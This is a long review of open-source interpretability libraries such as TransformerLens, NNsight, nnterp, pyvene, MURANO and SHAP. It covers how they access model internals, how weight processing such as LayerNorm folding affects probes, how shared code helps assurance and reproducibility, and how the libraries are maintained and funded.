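Most open-weight language models run on Hugging Face's transformers library. The library implements each architecture separately, so the same component can have different names in different models. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for interpretability libraries. A library can rewrite the models in a uniform style and risk small numerical differences from the originals, or use the originals and leave users to deal with the inconsistent names.

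**TransformerLens 1 and 2** rewrote models to use a single transformer implementation, HookedTransformer, with a hook at every point of interest, and converted each model's weights to fit it. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, users can run interpretability code written for one model on another by changing the model's name, but the implementation has so many options that it is hard to read.

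Adding models was the larger problem. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that every new architecture took significant work, and that any divergence from the Hugging Face version could become a bug. When version 2.0 was released, the library supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept accumulating. For assurance work, the possible divergence matters more than the delay, because an experiment on a rewritten model is evidence about the original only if the two compute the same thing.

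**NNsight** leaves the model's original code in place and works with any PyTorch network, including ones that are not language models. The user writes ordinary PyTorch commands inside a block of code called a trace. In the 2024 design, NNsight first records these commands as a graph, with "getters" that take activations from the model and "setters" that put changed ones back, and then runs the graph alongside the model. The graph must not contain a loop, so a change to layer 3 cannot depend on a value from layer 8 in the same run, because layer 8 depends on layer 3. Since the graph is separate from the model, users can save it to a file or send it to a remote service called NDIF.

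Later versions of *nnsight* instead run the user's code in a separate thread, according to NDIF's page for version 0.6.2. The thread waits until the model reaches the requested component, and PyTorch hooks then deliver the actual activation. The user must request components in the order the model runs them, so asking for layer 5 and then layer 2 causes an error. Values disappear at the end of the trace unless the user saves them.

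When a library uses a model's original code, users have to deal with that code's inconsistencies. A GPT-2 layer returns a tuple whose first item is the residual stream, while layers in other models return the residual stream directly. These formats can also change between releases, as they did for Llama and Qwen in version 4.54 of transformers, which led to silent errors in experiments.

**nnterp** adds uniform names for model components to NNsight. When loading GPT-2, for example, nnterp renames `transformer.h` to `layers` and `attn` to `self_attn`, but the original names remain available. `model.layers_output[5]` returns the residual stream after layer 5 in every supported model, whether or not the model packs it in a tuple. nnterp also runs a few checks when it loads a model.

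Dumas says in one place that nnterp covers more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families, says in another that it covers 21 families, and lists 26 tested model classes. Uniform names do not help much where the Hugging Face code lacks a convenient access point. To read attention weights, nnterp must use a slower version of attention and find the right variable inside the original function, so a Hugging Face release that renames the variable can break the feature. Four of the 26 classes did not yet support reading attention weights. The library also had no uniform access to the queries, keys and values from which an attention head computes its weights and output.

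TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, stopped reimplementing models as its main approach. Its new TransformerBridge loads the Hugging Face model and attaches the library's familiar hooks through an adapter. The *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to define the model's settings, a map from the library's standard component names to the model's own parts, and the conversions that put the weights into a standard shape. Contributors still have to write an adapter for each architecture, but they no longer have to reproduce the model's computation. Larson reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, and a later description by TransformerLens gives more than 50 architecture families.

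According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.normalization module*, the bridge wraps the model's normalisation layers but computes them with its own code, so their results could still differ from the original's. At release, the bridge also lacked some older features, including the option to spread a model over several graphics processors. Larson describes its support for Mamba, an architecture without attention, as a proof of concept.

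The table shows how to read the residual stream after GPT-2's sixth layer in each library. The libraries all count layers from zero, so this layer is number 5.

| Library | Code that computes the outputs | Architectures | Residual stream after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | Its own rewritten transformer | Roughly two dozen families at 2.0 | `cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]` |
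| NNsight | The original PyTorch code | Any PyTorch network | `model.transformer.h[5].output[0]` |
| nnterp | The original code, through NNsight | 16 or 21 families | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | The original code, apart from normalisation | 48 at release | `cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]` |

The numbers of architectures are not strictly comparable, because one project may count as a family what another counts as several architectures.

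TransformerLens 3.0 still accepts the old hook names, but users should check what each one returns. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid` as old names for the same new hook. The first sounds like the attention block's output, and the second like the residual stream after the block has added that output. A user can find out which one the hook returns by subtracting the residual stream before the block from the residual stream after it and comparing the difference with the hook's value.

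Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of four libraries on three models before the release of TransformerLens 3.0. TransformerLens took about 3.4 times as long as NNsight to load Llama 3.1 8B, probably because it had to convert the weights. Patching a batch of 32 examples took roughly the same time in every library on Llama and Gemma-7B, but on GPT2-XL TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others. The researchers conclude that users with their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its features and ease of use.

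The software that runs the model makes a larger difference. *vLLM-Lens* presents a plugin for vLLM, a program that companies use to serve language models quickly. The plugin gives access only to the residual stream. In its developers' benchmark, it generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and stored one layer's residual stream 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimised the plugin for, and they report that an unreleased version of NNsight matched it on a single graphics processor.

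vLLM has its own code for each architecture, so "the original model" is a relative term. If a company serves its model through vLLM, even an exact copy of the Hugging Face version is not the code that its customers use.

### LayerNorm folding

Older versions of TransformerLens also changed a model's weights when loading it. The reason was LayerNorm, a step that most GPT-style models apply before each attention and feed-forward block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The model then multiplies the result by a weight matrix.

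Folding moves the learned scale into that matrix. *further comments*, a file of notes from the TransformerLens project, gives the formula as W_eff = w·W, where w is the scale and W the weights, and the bias moves in a similar way. Take a vector with only two numbers and no bias:

- The residual stream is (6, 2). Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalised vector is (1, −1).
- The learned scale is (2, 0.5), and the weights that read the result are (1, 3).

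| | Stored activation | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | (1 × 2, −1 × 0.5) = (2, −0.5) | (1, 3) | 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 |
| Folded | (1, −1) | (1 × 2, 3 × 0.5) = (2, 1.5) | 1 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5 |

Folding leaves the output unchanged but makes the weights easier to interpret. Judging by the original weights, the second number appears to matter three times as much as the first. After folding, the first clearly matters more, because the scale had enlarged the first number and shrunk the second. Folding cannot remove the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the input.

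TransformerLens applied two other changes by default, both of which subtract means. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes them:

- **Centring the writing weights** removes the mean from everything that a block adds to the residual stream. In the example, the residual stream becomes (2, −2) instead of (6, 2), and LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1). The change is harmless only if the model subtracts the mean anyway. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which does not, and which would turn the two vectors into (1.34, 0.45) and (1, −1).
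- **Centring the unembedding** subtracts the same amount from every logit. If a vocabulary had two tokens with logits 5 and 3, they would become 1 and −1. Their difference and the probabilities stay the same, so a patching score based on a logit difference is unaffected, but one based on a single logit may change.

TransformerBridge applies none of these changes when it loads a model. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour, and users who depend on the old weights should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. That command also moves a constant from each attention head into a bias shared by the whole layer, as the older library did.

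A user who switches to the bridge without this command gets the same probabilities as before, apart from rounding, but some of the activations differ. This can invalidate a saved probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. Suppose a probe multiplies the two numbers in the activation after LayerNorm by 1 and 2, adds the results, and classifies the text as deceptive if the sum is positive. The sum is −1 with the folded activation (1, −1) and 1 with the unfolded activation (2, −0.5), so the probe now classifies the same text the opposite way. No error message appears, because both activations have two numbers.

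Steering vectors, which users add to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction, can also lose strength when moved from a folded model to an unfolded one. Adding (1, 0) raises the output by 2 in the folded model but by only 1 in the unfolded one.

Folding does not change the residual stream, but centring does, and this can affect a probe. A probe that adds the two numbers would get 0 from the centred stream and 8 from the original. A steering vector in the residual stream keeps its effect, because the next LayerNorm removes the mean in either case. Anyone who reuses a saved probe or steering vector therefore needs to know where in the model the activations came from and how the library had processed the weights. The label "GPT-2 in TransformerLens 3.0" is not enough to determine how the weights were processed, because the bridge can run with or without the old processing.

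### Declared interventions and learned features

In TransformerLens and NNsight, users write an experiment as program code. The Stanford library pyvene instead separates the description of an intervention from the code that performs it. The user fills in a configuration, a structured list that names the layer, the component and the type of intervention, such as replacing the activation, adding to it or just collecting it (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The library then attaches one set of hooks to save activations and another to overwrite them. Users can save and publish the configuration with the model, so others can load the altered model without reconstructing the experiment from a script.

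A written description of an experiment is easier to get wrong than a saved setting. Wu and colleagues describe position 3 as the third token in one example and as the fourth in another. Because pyvene counts from zero, position 3 is the fourth token, which is "Spain" in "The capital of Spain is". A reader who followed the first description by hand would patch the word "of", whereas the program always interprets the saved setting, 3, as the fourth token.

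pyvene also supports recurrent networks, which use the same component again for each step of a sequence. An ordinary hook would fire at every step, so the library keeps count and acts only at the step that the user chose. Wu and colleagues used it to reproduce a well-known study of where GPT2-XL stores facts, in about 20 lines of code. They acknowledge that support for complex interventions makes the library less efficient, and they had yet to adapt it to models that need several graphics processors.

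Some of pyvene's interventions have their own parameters, which the library can train. Wu and colleagues looked for where Pythia-6.9B represents gender when it completes sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every component. A trained intervention, which had to change the pronoun by swapping the activations' values along a single direction, worked in far fewer places. The probe had found information in the activations that the model did not necessarily use.

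Such a search requires researchers to choose a property in advance. To look for properties without specifying them first, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. They then try to work out what each pattern represents. Researchers can use the SAELens library to train these networks or load ones that other people have trained. Because an autoencoder learns from activations at one point in the model, it can fail in the same way as a saved probe if a user applies it to activations from a model with differently processed weights.

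## What does shared code offer researchers who assure models?

Developers of interpretability libraries say that sharing code lets other teams rerun a result or compare methods under the same conditions, lets outsiders read the program that produced a score, and saves people from writing the same code twice. Some libraries also let people study models too large for their own computers. For an assurance case, saving engineers' time matters less than letting a reviewer repeat the calculation and check the program.

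### Rerunning an experiment

Studying a language model's internals usually involves several operations, and researchers who use a different library for each have to write code that renames components, converts data and runs everything in the right order. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt that organises this work as a pipeline, an ordered list of steps such as loading prompts, recording activations, patching and measuring the effect. The framework accesses the model through nnterp and NNsight and uses SAELens for sparse autoencoders.

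Each step in MURANO declares which named results it reads and writes. Before a step runs, MURANO checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type. It also warns the user if two steps would store different results under the same name. Components have standard written addresses, so a reader does not have to guess which position the researcher patched. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

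MURANO's saved results can include prompts, activations and scores, but each step keeps its own settings, so a colleague needs the script as well as the results file. MURANO also skips values it has no format for saving, usually with a warning, and does not check that a step's output matches its declared type. To rerun the pipeline exactly, the colleague would also need the same releases of nnterp, NNsight and the underlying transformers library.

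Bayat Makou and colleagues used MURANO to repeat parts of two published studies. In the first, Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that help GPT-2 end a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John are in a shop and John hands over a drink, the missing last word is "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For each head, MURANO replaced the output at the last token with the output from a corrupted prompt and recorded the change in the score. In the second study, Marks and Tegmark computed a "truth direction" by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations for a false statement should make Llama 2 13B more likely to label it true.

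| Finding | Original study | MURANO |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that most favour the correct name | Layer 9, heads 6 and 9; layer 10, head 0 | The same three |
| Heads that most oppose it | Layer 10, head 7; layer 11, head 10 | The same two |
| Tests in which the three favouring heads promote the name into the top five tokens | 100% | 96–100% |
| Share of the true–false gap covered by adding the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
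| Share covered by subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Other results matched less well. Wang and colleagues also reported a group of earlier heads that influence where the three favouring heads attend. When MURANO corrupted this influence, the score fell for two of the three heads, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but rose by 4.9% for the third. Replacing the outputs of all three favouring heads with averages raised the score from 3.484 to 3.520, so this test does not show that the model needs them. In the truth study, the accuracy of small classifiers trained on the activations differed from the published figures by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

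Rewriting an experiment in new software is in one respect a stronger check than rerunning the original script, because rerunning the script repeats any error in it. However, MURANO's developers ran both reproductions themselves, with fixed prompts and settings, and they state that the case studies do not directly evaluate reproducibility. A direct test would involve giving the same pipeline to other groups and comparing their results.

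### Less code and comparable conditions

Bayat Makou and colleagues also counted how many program statements the core of each experiment needed. The search through GPT-2's heads took 17 with MURANO and 35 with NNsight alone. One intervention in the truth study took 10 instead of 14, and an experiment with a sparse autoencoder took 13, compared with 24 when they used SAELens directly. The counts leave out imports, comments and shared set-up, and the developers warn that these counts do not measure usability.

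A shorter script leaves its writer fewer opportunities for error and its reviewer less to read. The rest of the calculation runs inside MURANO and the libraries it depends on, so a reviewer who wants to check all of it has to read their code too. Reviewing a library is easier to justify than reviewing a private script, because other assessors who use the same release can reuse the review.

A common interface can also make comparisons fairer. Interpreto, for example, offers ten attribution methods and lets the user choose whether to score tokens, words or sentences. Otherwise, one method might split "unhappiness" into three tokens while another scored the whole word, and their rankings would not be comparable. The library also includes two measures of faithfulness, insertion and deletion, that users can apply to the methods' results.

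Poché and colleagues describe how a developer might use several methods to find out why a classifier confuses emotions. The developer first runs Kernel SHAP. The highlighted words look plausible, although several of the predictions are wrong. Next, the developer uses Interpreto to search the model's activations for recurring patterns and calculate how much each one matters for each emotion. The results suggest that the classifier does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well. The developer checks further and finds that the data sources number the emotions differently, which explains the errors. The scenario is only an illustration, but it shows why switching methods easily is useful, because the word scores alone did not reveal the labelling fault.

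Running methods under the same conditions doesn't settle which is best, because the measures used to judge them can give conflicting results. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* cites one evaluation in which both plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method for images, passed the tests, and another in which Grad-CAM was rated among the best but plain gradients were not. A library can make a comparison easy to repeat even though experts disagree about what it measures.

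### Explanations in a healthcare safety case

In that healthcare paper, the safety engineer Yan Jia and colleagues also work through an example of how explanations can support a safety case for a model used with intensive-care patients on ventilators. Doctors who remove a patient's breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, but waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour.

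The developers compared six kinds of model by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates two classes. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network they chose scored 0.923, while logistic regression, which people can usually read without explanation software, scored 0.827. Having chosen the network for its performance, the developers needed another way to show clinicians what it had learnt, so they used three explanation methods.

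**Influence functions** helped them decide which patients to include in the training data. For some patients, doctors had to reinsert the tube within 48 hours, perhaps because they had removed it too early, and these examples might teach the network to recommend early removal. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and another without them, then examined a patient for whom only the second network gave the correct answer. They scored each training example z by its effect on the prediction for this test patient t:

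score(z) = ∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the network's error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error over the training data. A positive score means giving z more weight in training would reduce the error for the test patient, and a negative score means it would increase the error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tubes had to go back in. The developers left this group out of the training data.

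DeepLIFT, an attribution method, showed which features influenced the chosen network. Averaged over the whole dataset, the patient's sedation level scored highest, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking. Jia and colleagues used each feature's lowest value in the data as the reference input, and a different reference could have changed the ranking. The lowest value on the sedation scale means the deepest sedation, so the top score measures the effect of being more awake than the most sedated patient.

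**Counterfactual examples** are altered inputs that reverse a prediction. Jia and colleagues used DiCE, a program that looks for small and plausible changes, on a patient for whom the network recommended continued ventilation. Each of the three examples it produced changed at least five of the 25 features to switch the recommendation to removing the tube. They take this as a sign that the prediction is robust, but acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust.

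Jia and colleagues then arranged the results as a tree of claims and evidence. In one branch, the claim that the network relies on medically valid associations rests on two smaller claims, that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice of method and that clinical evidence agrees with its ranking. The tree contains no claim that the program computed the DeepLIFT scores correctly. A separate branch, which Jia and colleagues leave undeveloped, covers the correctness of the model's own software. They would check that software with established methods such as static analysis, which looks for bugs without running the code.

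An error in the explanation software could undermine the argument without changing its structure. For example, if a programmer put a minus sign in front of the influence formula, the most helpful and most harmful patients would swap places, and the developers might remove the wrong ones. Shared code lets a reviewer look for such errors. Jia and colleagues published their code for applying the methods, and outsiders can also get the database.

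The study concludes that explanations are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves", and that clinical trials will often be necessary too. Nobody had yet used the network in patient care. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* is more sceptical, arguing that a model can have the properties people want without being explainable and that the benefits of explanations remain unproven in practice. The ventilator study partly answers this, since the influence scores led to a real change in the training data. But the developers based that analysis on one test patient, and removing the group changed the network's accuracy only slightly. The study therefore doesn't show that the change would make patients safer.

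### Libraries from assurance programmes

Most interpretability libraries come from general research, but a few come from programmes that work on safety-critical systems. Interpreto received support from DEEL and FOR, two programmes run jointly by the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the AI cluster ANITI. The French state and industrial partners fund both programmes. One of Interpreto's developers works at Thales Avionics. DEEL also produced Xplique, an earlier library for explaining deep-learning models.

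Poché and colleagues built Interpreto to make research methods easier to use on language models, and they do not present its output as certification evidence. They advise users to treat explanations as clues and to confirm them with further tests, such as removing a component or changing the input. They cite a 2026 case study by Mussot and colleagues on NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways, as evidence that the library is useful in practice. The case study documents a use in a safety-critical industry, but three of its four authors also developed Interpreto, so it provides little evidence of how the library would perform for an independent assessor.

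The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) has closer ties to official testing. Its developer, the American software company Kitware, took part in an explainable-AI programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2017, then built the toolkit's first version in a one-year follow-on project. The toolkit is now part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Department of Defense programme that develops software for testing AI models. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for the programme's second phase, which covers XAITK and a separate toolkit for testing robustness.

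XAITK's main package, xaitk-saliency, produces saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image. According to its project page, the package covers image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning. Hu, Tunison and colleagues show in *Xaitk-Saliency* how it can help compare two object detectors. For instance, if two detectors found the same number of vehicles, a tester who only counted correct detections would not notice if one relied on the vehicles and the other on the road around them.

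JATIC's shared protocols specify how its tools exchange models and data, so that a tester can more easily use the same detector with both the saliency and robustness tools. XAITK's *JATIC* documentation describes two ways to fit the package to these protocols, by replacing its existing object detection interface or by wrapping it. Either would save testers from writing their own connecting code for each pair of tools.

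Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* page, a contractor's description of its own product, says that the programme aims to make its tools broadly available across the department and to change how the department tests AI. The contracts show that the department is willing to pay for explanation software as part of its testing, but they don't identify any system that testers approved or rejected because of a saliency map.

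### Studying models on someone else's computers

An open licence is of limited use to a researcher who cannot run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. The researcher would have to split the model across at least eleven processors and adapt the experiment's code to work with the split model.

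Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers from the survey by Ferrando and colleagues. In 60.6% of those published since February 2023, the largest open model studied scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Much more capable open models had become available in that period, so the team suspects that cost and engineering partly explain the use of weaker ones. This is a problem for assurance because a result from a small model may not hold for the larger model that an organisation wants to use.

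Their answer is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight and adds the setting `remote=True`. In the 2024 design, the following then happens:

1. NNsight turns the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF as a text file.
2. The server combines this graph with the model's own computation. For a model spread over many processors, each processor receives the whole graph but holds only part of the weights.
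3. The server runs the experiment without permanently changing the model, so other people can use the same copy.
4. The researcher gets back only the values that the experiment asked to save.

In a patching experiment, the NDIF server can save a lot of time by calculating the difference between two logits and returning that one number instead of whole layers of activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. The two ran models at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals had to send activations to the user's computer and back. In another test, the researchers ran patching experiments on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

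Because the experiment is saved as a file, researchers can also keep successive versions, and another group can run the same file without first reproducing the original computing set-up. But an assessor working remotely cannot inspect the machine, and would have to rely on the operator to say which weights and software it used. The assessor may also be unable to send confidential inputs, such as patient records, to an outside service. NDIF's server code is public, so a hospital or regulator with enough computing power could run its own copy.

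NDIF cannot provide access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because their owners keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer a similar service themselves, and encourage them to do so. NDIF's users do not need direct access to the stored weights, so a company could in principle run outsiders' experiments without handing over the model. Any such access would depend on the company's cooperation.

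Companies also have internal tools, such as Garçon, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to inspect large models on remote computers. Because Garçon lets researchers run any code, they cannot safely share one copy of a model, so each user needs a separate one. Outsiders cannot use Garçon or read its code. If a company relied on results from such a tool in an assurance case, reviewers could assess the reasoning but could not check the program or repeat the experiment. They could use a public library to test the same method on an open model, which would show whether the method can work but would not confirm the company's result for its own model.

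### One fault in many studies

Teams that share a library also share its faults. If ten teams study the same question and each writes its own program, with a 10% chance of a serious error, one result will be wrong on average, and the other nine will probably contradict it. If all ten use the same library, with a 2% chance of a serious error, the expected number of wrong results falls to 0.2. But if the library does have a serious error, all ten results will be wrong, and their agreement will make them look well supported.

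Version 4.54 of the transformers library is an example of a shared problem, because its Llama and Qwen layers stopped wrapping the residual stream in a tuple. Before the update, a script that read item 0 of a layer's output got the activations for every prompt in a batch. Afterward, the same line returned the activations for only the first prompt. If the next step accepted data of either shape, the script could finish and report an ordinary-looking number.

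According to Dumas, nnterp's automatic checks caught the change on the first day. One of them tests whether the outputs of a model's components have the expected shape. Once a library includes such a check, all its users benefit, whereas ten teams with private scripts would each have to think of it themselves. Dumas cautions that the checks do not guarantee correctness and may miss subtler bugs.

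Supporters of open code argue that outsiders can find its faults, and in this case the difference was easy to detect once someone tested for it. Finding the cause of a discrepancy can be much harder. Peter and colleagues did not explain why their heart-recording pictures conflicted, although both libraries are open source. Anyone with the time and a reason to do so could continue the investigation.

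Comparing MURANO with a script written directly in NNsight would not reveal an error in NNsight, since both depend on it. To check an important claim, an assessor could repeat a small part of the experiment with plain PyTorch hooks, which would bypass both libraries. Any error in PyTorch or the model's own code would remain.

When somebody finds a fault in a shared library, the developers can correct it for everyone who installs the new release. This does not correct results already published, but if the researchers stated which release they used, readers can identify the affected studies and rerun them. Readers could not do this if each team had made its own mistake in a private script.

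## Who writes the libraries, and how long are they maintained?

A correction to a shared library reaches users only if somebody writes it and publishes a new release. Libraries need corrections even when their own code stays the same, because the packages they depend on keep changing. In March 2025, for example, SHAP's developers fixed a bug that produced incorrect scores for missing data in tree models when SHAP ran with newer versions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package. How soon users get a fix like this depends on who maintains the library and who, if anyone, pays for the work.

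### What sponsors reward

LIME and SHAP began as academic projects at the University of Washington, where Ribeiro and Lundberg were doctoral students. Students earn credit for publishing a method, but little for keeping its code compatible with new versions of Python. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues note in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) that work on research software may decline once the paper is out or the grant has ended. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (2019) reports that in January 2019, 44% of the repositories it covered had fewer than ten commits, or recorded changes, and only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days.

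Companies can pay engineers to maintain a library. Captum belongs to Meta's PyTorch project, AI Explainability 360 began at IBM, InterpretML comes from Microsoft, and Seldon, which sells software for running models, develops Alibi. A company has a reason to maintain a library that makes its other products more attractive, as Captum does for PyTorch, but it can move the engineers to other work if its plans change.

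Company backing has had mixed results among robustness tools, which test whether altered inputs can mislead a model. Owotogbe and colleagues found recent work on IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox but none on URET, another IBM tool. Microsoft had archived PromptBench, making its repository read-only, and had made no recent changes to Counterfit. IBM handed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a foundation, LF AI & Data, in June 2020. A project owned by a foundation is less exposed to changes in one company's plans, but it still needs programmers.

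Grants and donations usually pay for a particular improvement over a fixed period. They suit a project like the redesign of TransformerLens better than the routine work of answering bug reports, which has no end date. When the money runs out, the maintainer has to find more, continue as a volunteer or hand the library to someone else.

### SHAP and its community fork

The SHAP repository dates from November 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects. It later moved from Lundberg's personal account to one named after the library. This makes it easier for other people to take over, because the code's address no longer depends on one person.

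SHAP's release history shows a busy start, a slowdown and a recovery:

| Year | Releases, including small patches |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 |

These counts exaggerate the slowdown, because several of the 2019 releases only fixed another release from the same week. But after SHAP 0.41.0 came out on 16 June 2022, users waited 385 days for version 0.42.0. Meanwhile, NumPy, TensorFlow and other packages that SHAP worked with kept changing.

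Before version 0.42.0 was released, some users had started repairing SHAP in a fork (their own copy of the code), which a developer with the username dsgibbons hosted as the "Community Fork". Its contributors added support for Python 3.11, fixed failing tests and replaced commands that newer versions of NumPy, TensorFlow and scikit-learn were phasing out. SHAP's release notes give no reason for the fork, but the long gap between releases and the nature of the repairs suggest that maintenance of the original had fallen behind.

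The developers merged the fork into the main SHAP library in version 0.42.0, on 6 July 2023. The fork received its last change ten days later, according to Good First Issue's *dsgibbons/shap*, a page that lists open tasks for new contributors. If the fork had lasted, two programs with the same name and nearly the same code could have drifted apart, and anyone citing SHAP scores as evidence would have had to specify which program produced them.

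Two of the fork's most active contributors, connortann and thatlittleboy, wrote many of the changes in the next releases. In March 2024, the announcement of version 0.45.0 included a call for more maintainers. The developer CloseChoice, whose first contribution appeared in October 2023, took on a growing share of the work. Of the 17 changes listed for version 0.51.0, in March 2026, CloseChoice made nine, GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, made three, and five other people made one each.

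The next release, in May 2026, included work by more than 30 first-time contributors, many of whom corrected spelling, improved examples or added tests. The largest change rewrote the connection between SHAP's Python code and its faster compiled code. Its listed authors are CloseChoice, another developer and Anthropic's Claude. An experienced contributor fixed a bug in the GPU version of TreeExplainer that could send missing values down a different branch of the tree from the one the model used.

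The library has survived the slowdown, with two releases in the first five months of 2026. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 254 people who had contributed commits and 690 open issues, which include bug reports and requests. The number of contributors does not show how many could take over the library. A maintainer has to review changes and understand the calculations well enough to notice an error, and people do not learn to do that by correcting spelling.

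Active maintenance also causes problems for organisations that cannot update quickly. According to SHAP's project page, the developers follow SPEC 0, a shared schedule for dropping old versions of Python and scientific packages, and may not fix bugs that affect only older versions. Version 0.50.0, released in November 2025, dropped support for Python 3.9 and 3.10. A hospital that had validated its system on Python 3.10 would have to update Python, install the correction to TreeExplainer, and then check the system again.

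### TransformerLens and its maintainers

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic and modelled it on Garçon, the company's closed tool for inspecting language models. He later stopped working on the library. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who develops SAELens, asked software engineer Bryce Meyer to become the primary maintainer. Meyer started part-time in April.

Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many pull requests (changes proposed by outsiders) had been waiting a long time for a response. In his first month, he and the other contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people. Many reported problems were still open. Users had thus kept repairing and extending the library, but their work could not reach other users until someone had time to review it.

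Meyer also found that earlier 1.x releases had renamed or removed things that users' scripts relied on, though he did not know how many such changes there were. An experiment written for version 1.0 might therefore not work in version 1.17. From version 2.0 onwards, he adopted semantic versioning, in which each part of a version number shows a different kind of change. In version 2.3.1, for example, the 2 changes when developers remove something, the 3 when they add something, and the 1 when they only fix bugs. A researcher can then tell from the number whether an update might break a script, although a bug fix can still change the script's results.

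Meyer proposed a wrapper, which became TransformerBridge, to make new models easier to add. He sought money for it on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for him to manage the library for the rest of 2025.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the two months himself. He disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, but said he had no financial interest in it. Another supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, pointed out that more than 500 public repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and the AI safety organisations METR and Apollo Research. The library's maintenance for much of a year therefore depended on a request for less than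 a fiftieth of Kitware's $2.2 million contract for XAITK and its robustness toolkit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, and that the test version of 3.0 covered about 90% of the old library's uses.

In February 2026, Jonah Larson became primary maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. Larson is also a software engineer and had worked with Meyer in a previous job. He had followed the redesign since summer 2025 and contributed to the code since that autumn. Meyer continued to advise him while he finished version 3.0, which came out two months after the handover. Larson did not say in his announcement how his own work is funded.

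Both handovers depended on personal contacts. Bloom approached Meyer, and Meyer introduced Larson. This worked, but an organisation that relies on TransformerLens cannot assume that someone will find a suitable successor each time. Larson hopes to reduce the work per model with a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures. A maintainer would still have to check the drafts, because an adapter that connects a hook to the wrong component could give misleading results.

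A design change can also break older experiments, even in a well-maintained library. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer, the original way of loading models, in the next major version. Rerunning a study that used it will then require an older release and compatible versions of Python and PyTorch.

### How long robustness tools stay active

SHAP and TransformerLens are unusually popular, so their histories cannot show how long interpretability libraries usually last. A search found no study that counts active and inactive interpretability libraries. The nearest evidence comes from related kinds of software. Owotogbe and colleagues examined robustness tools. Like interpretability libraries, most of these tools are written by researchers, and many depend on PyTorch or TensorFlow.

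The team started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison. They then searched GitHub repositories and code separately for 43 terms, kept up to ten results from each search, and inspected 334 further candidates by hand. They accepted only reusable, openly licensed software with adequate documentation, which excluded tutorials and scripts written for a single paper. Seventeen candidates qualified, bringing the total to 28 tools.

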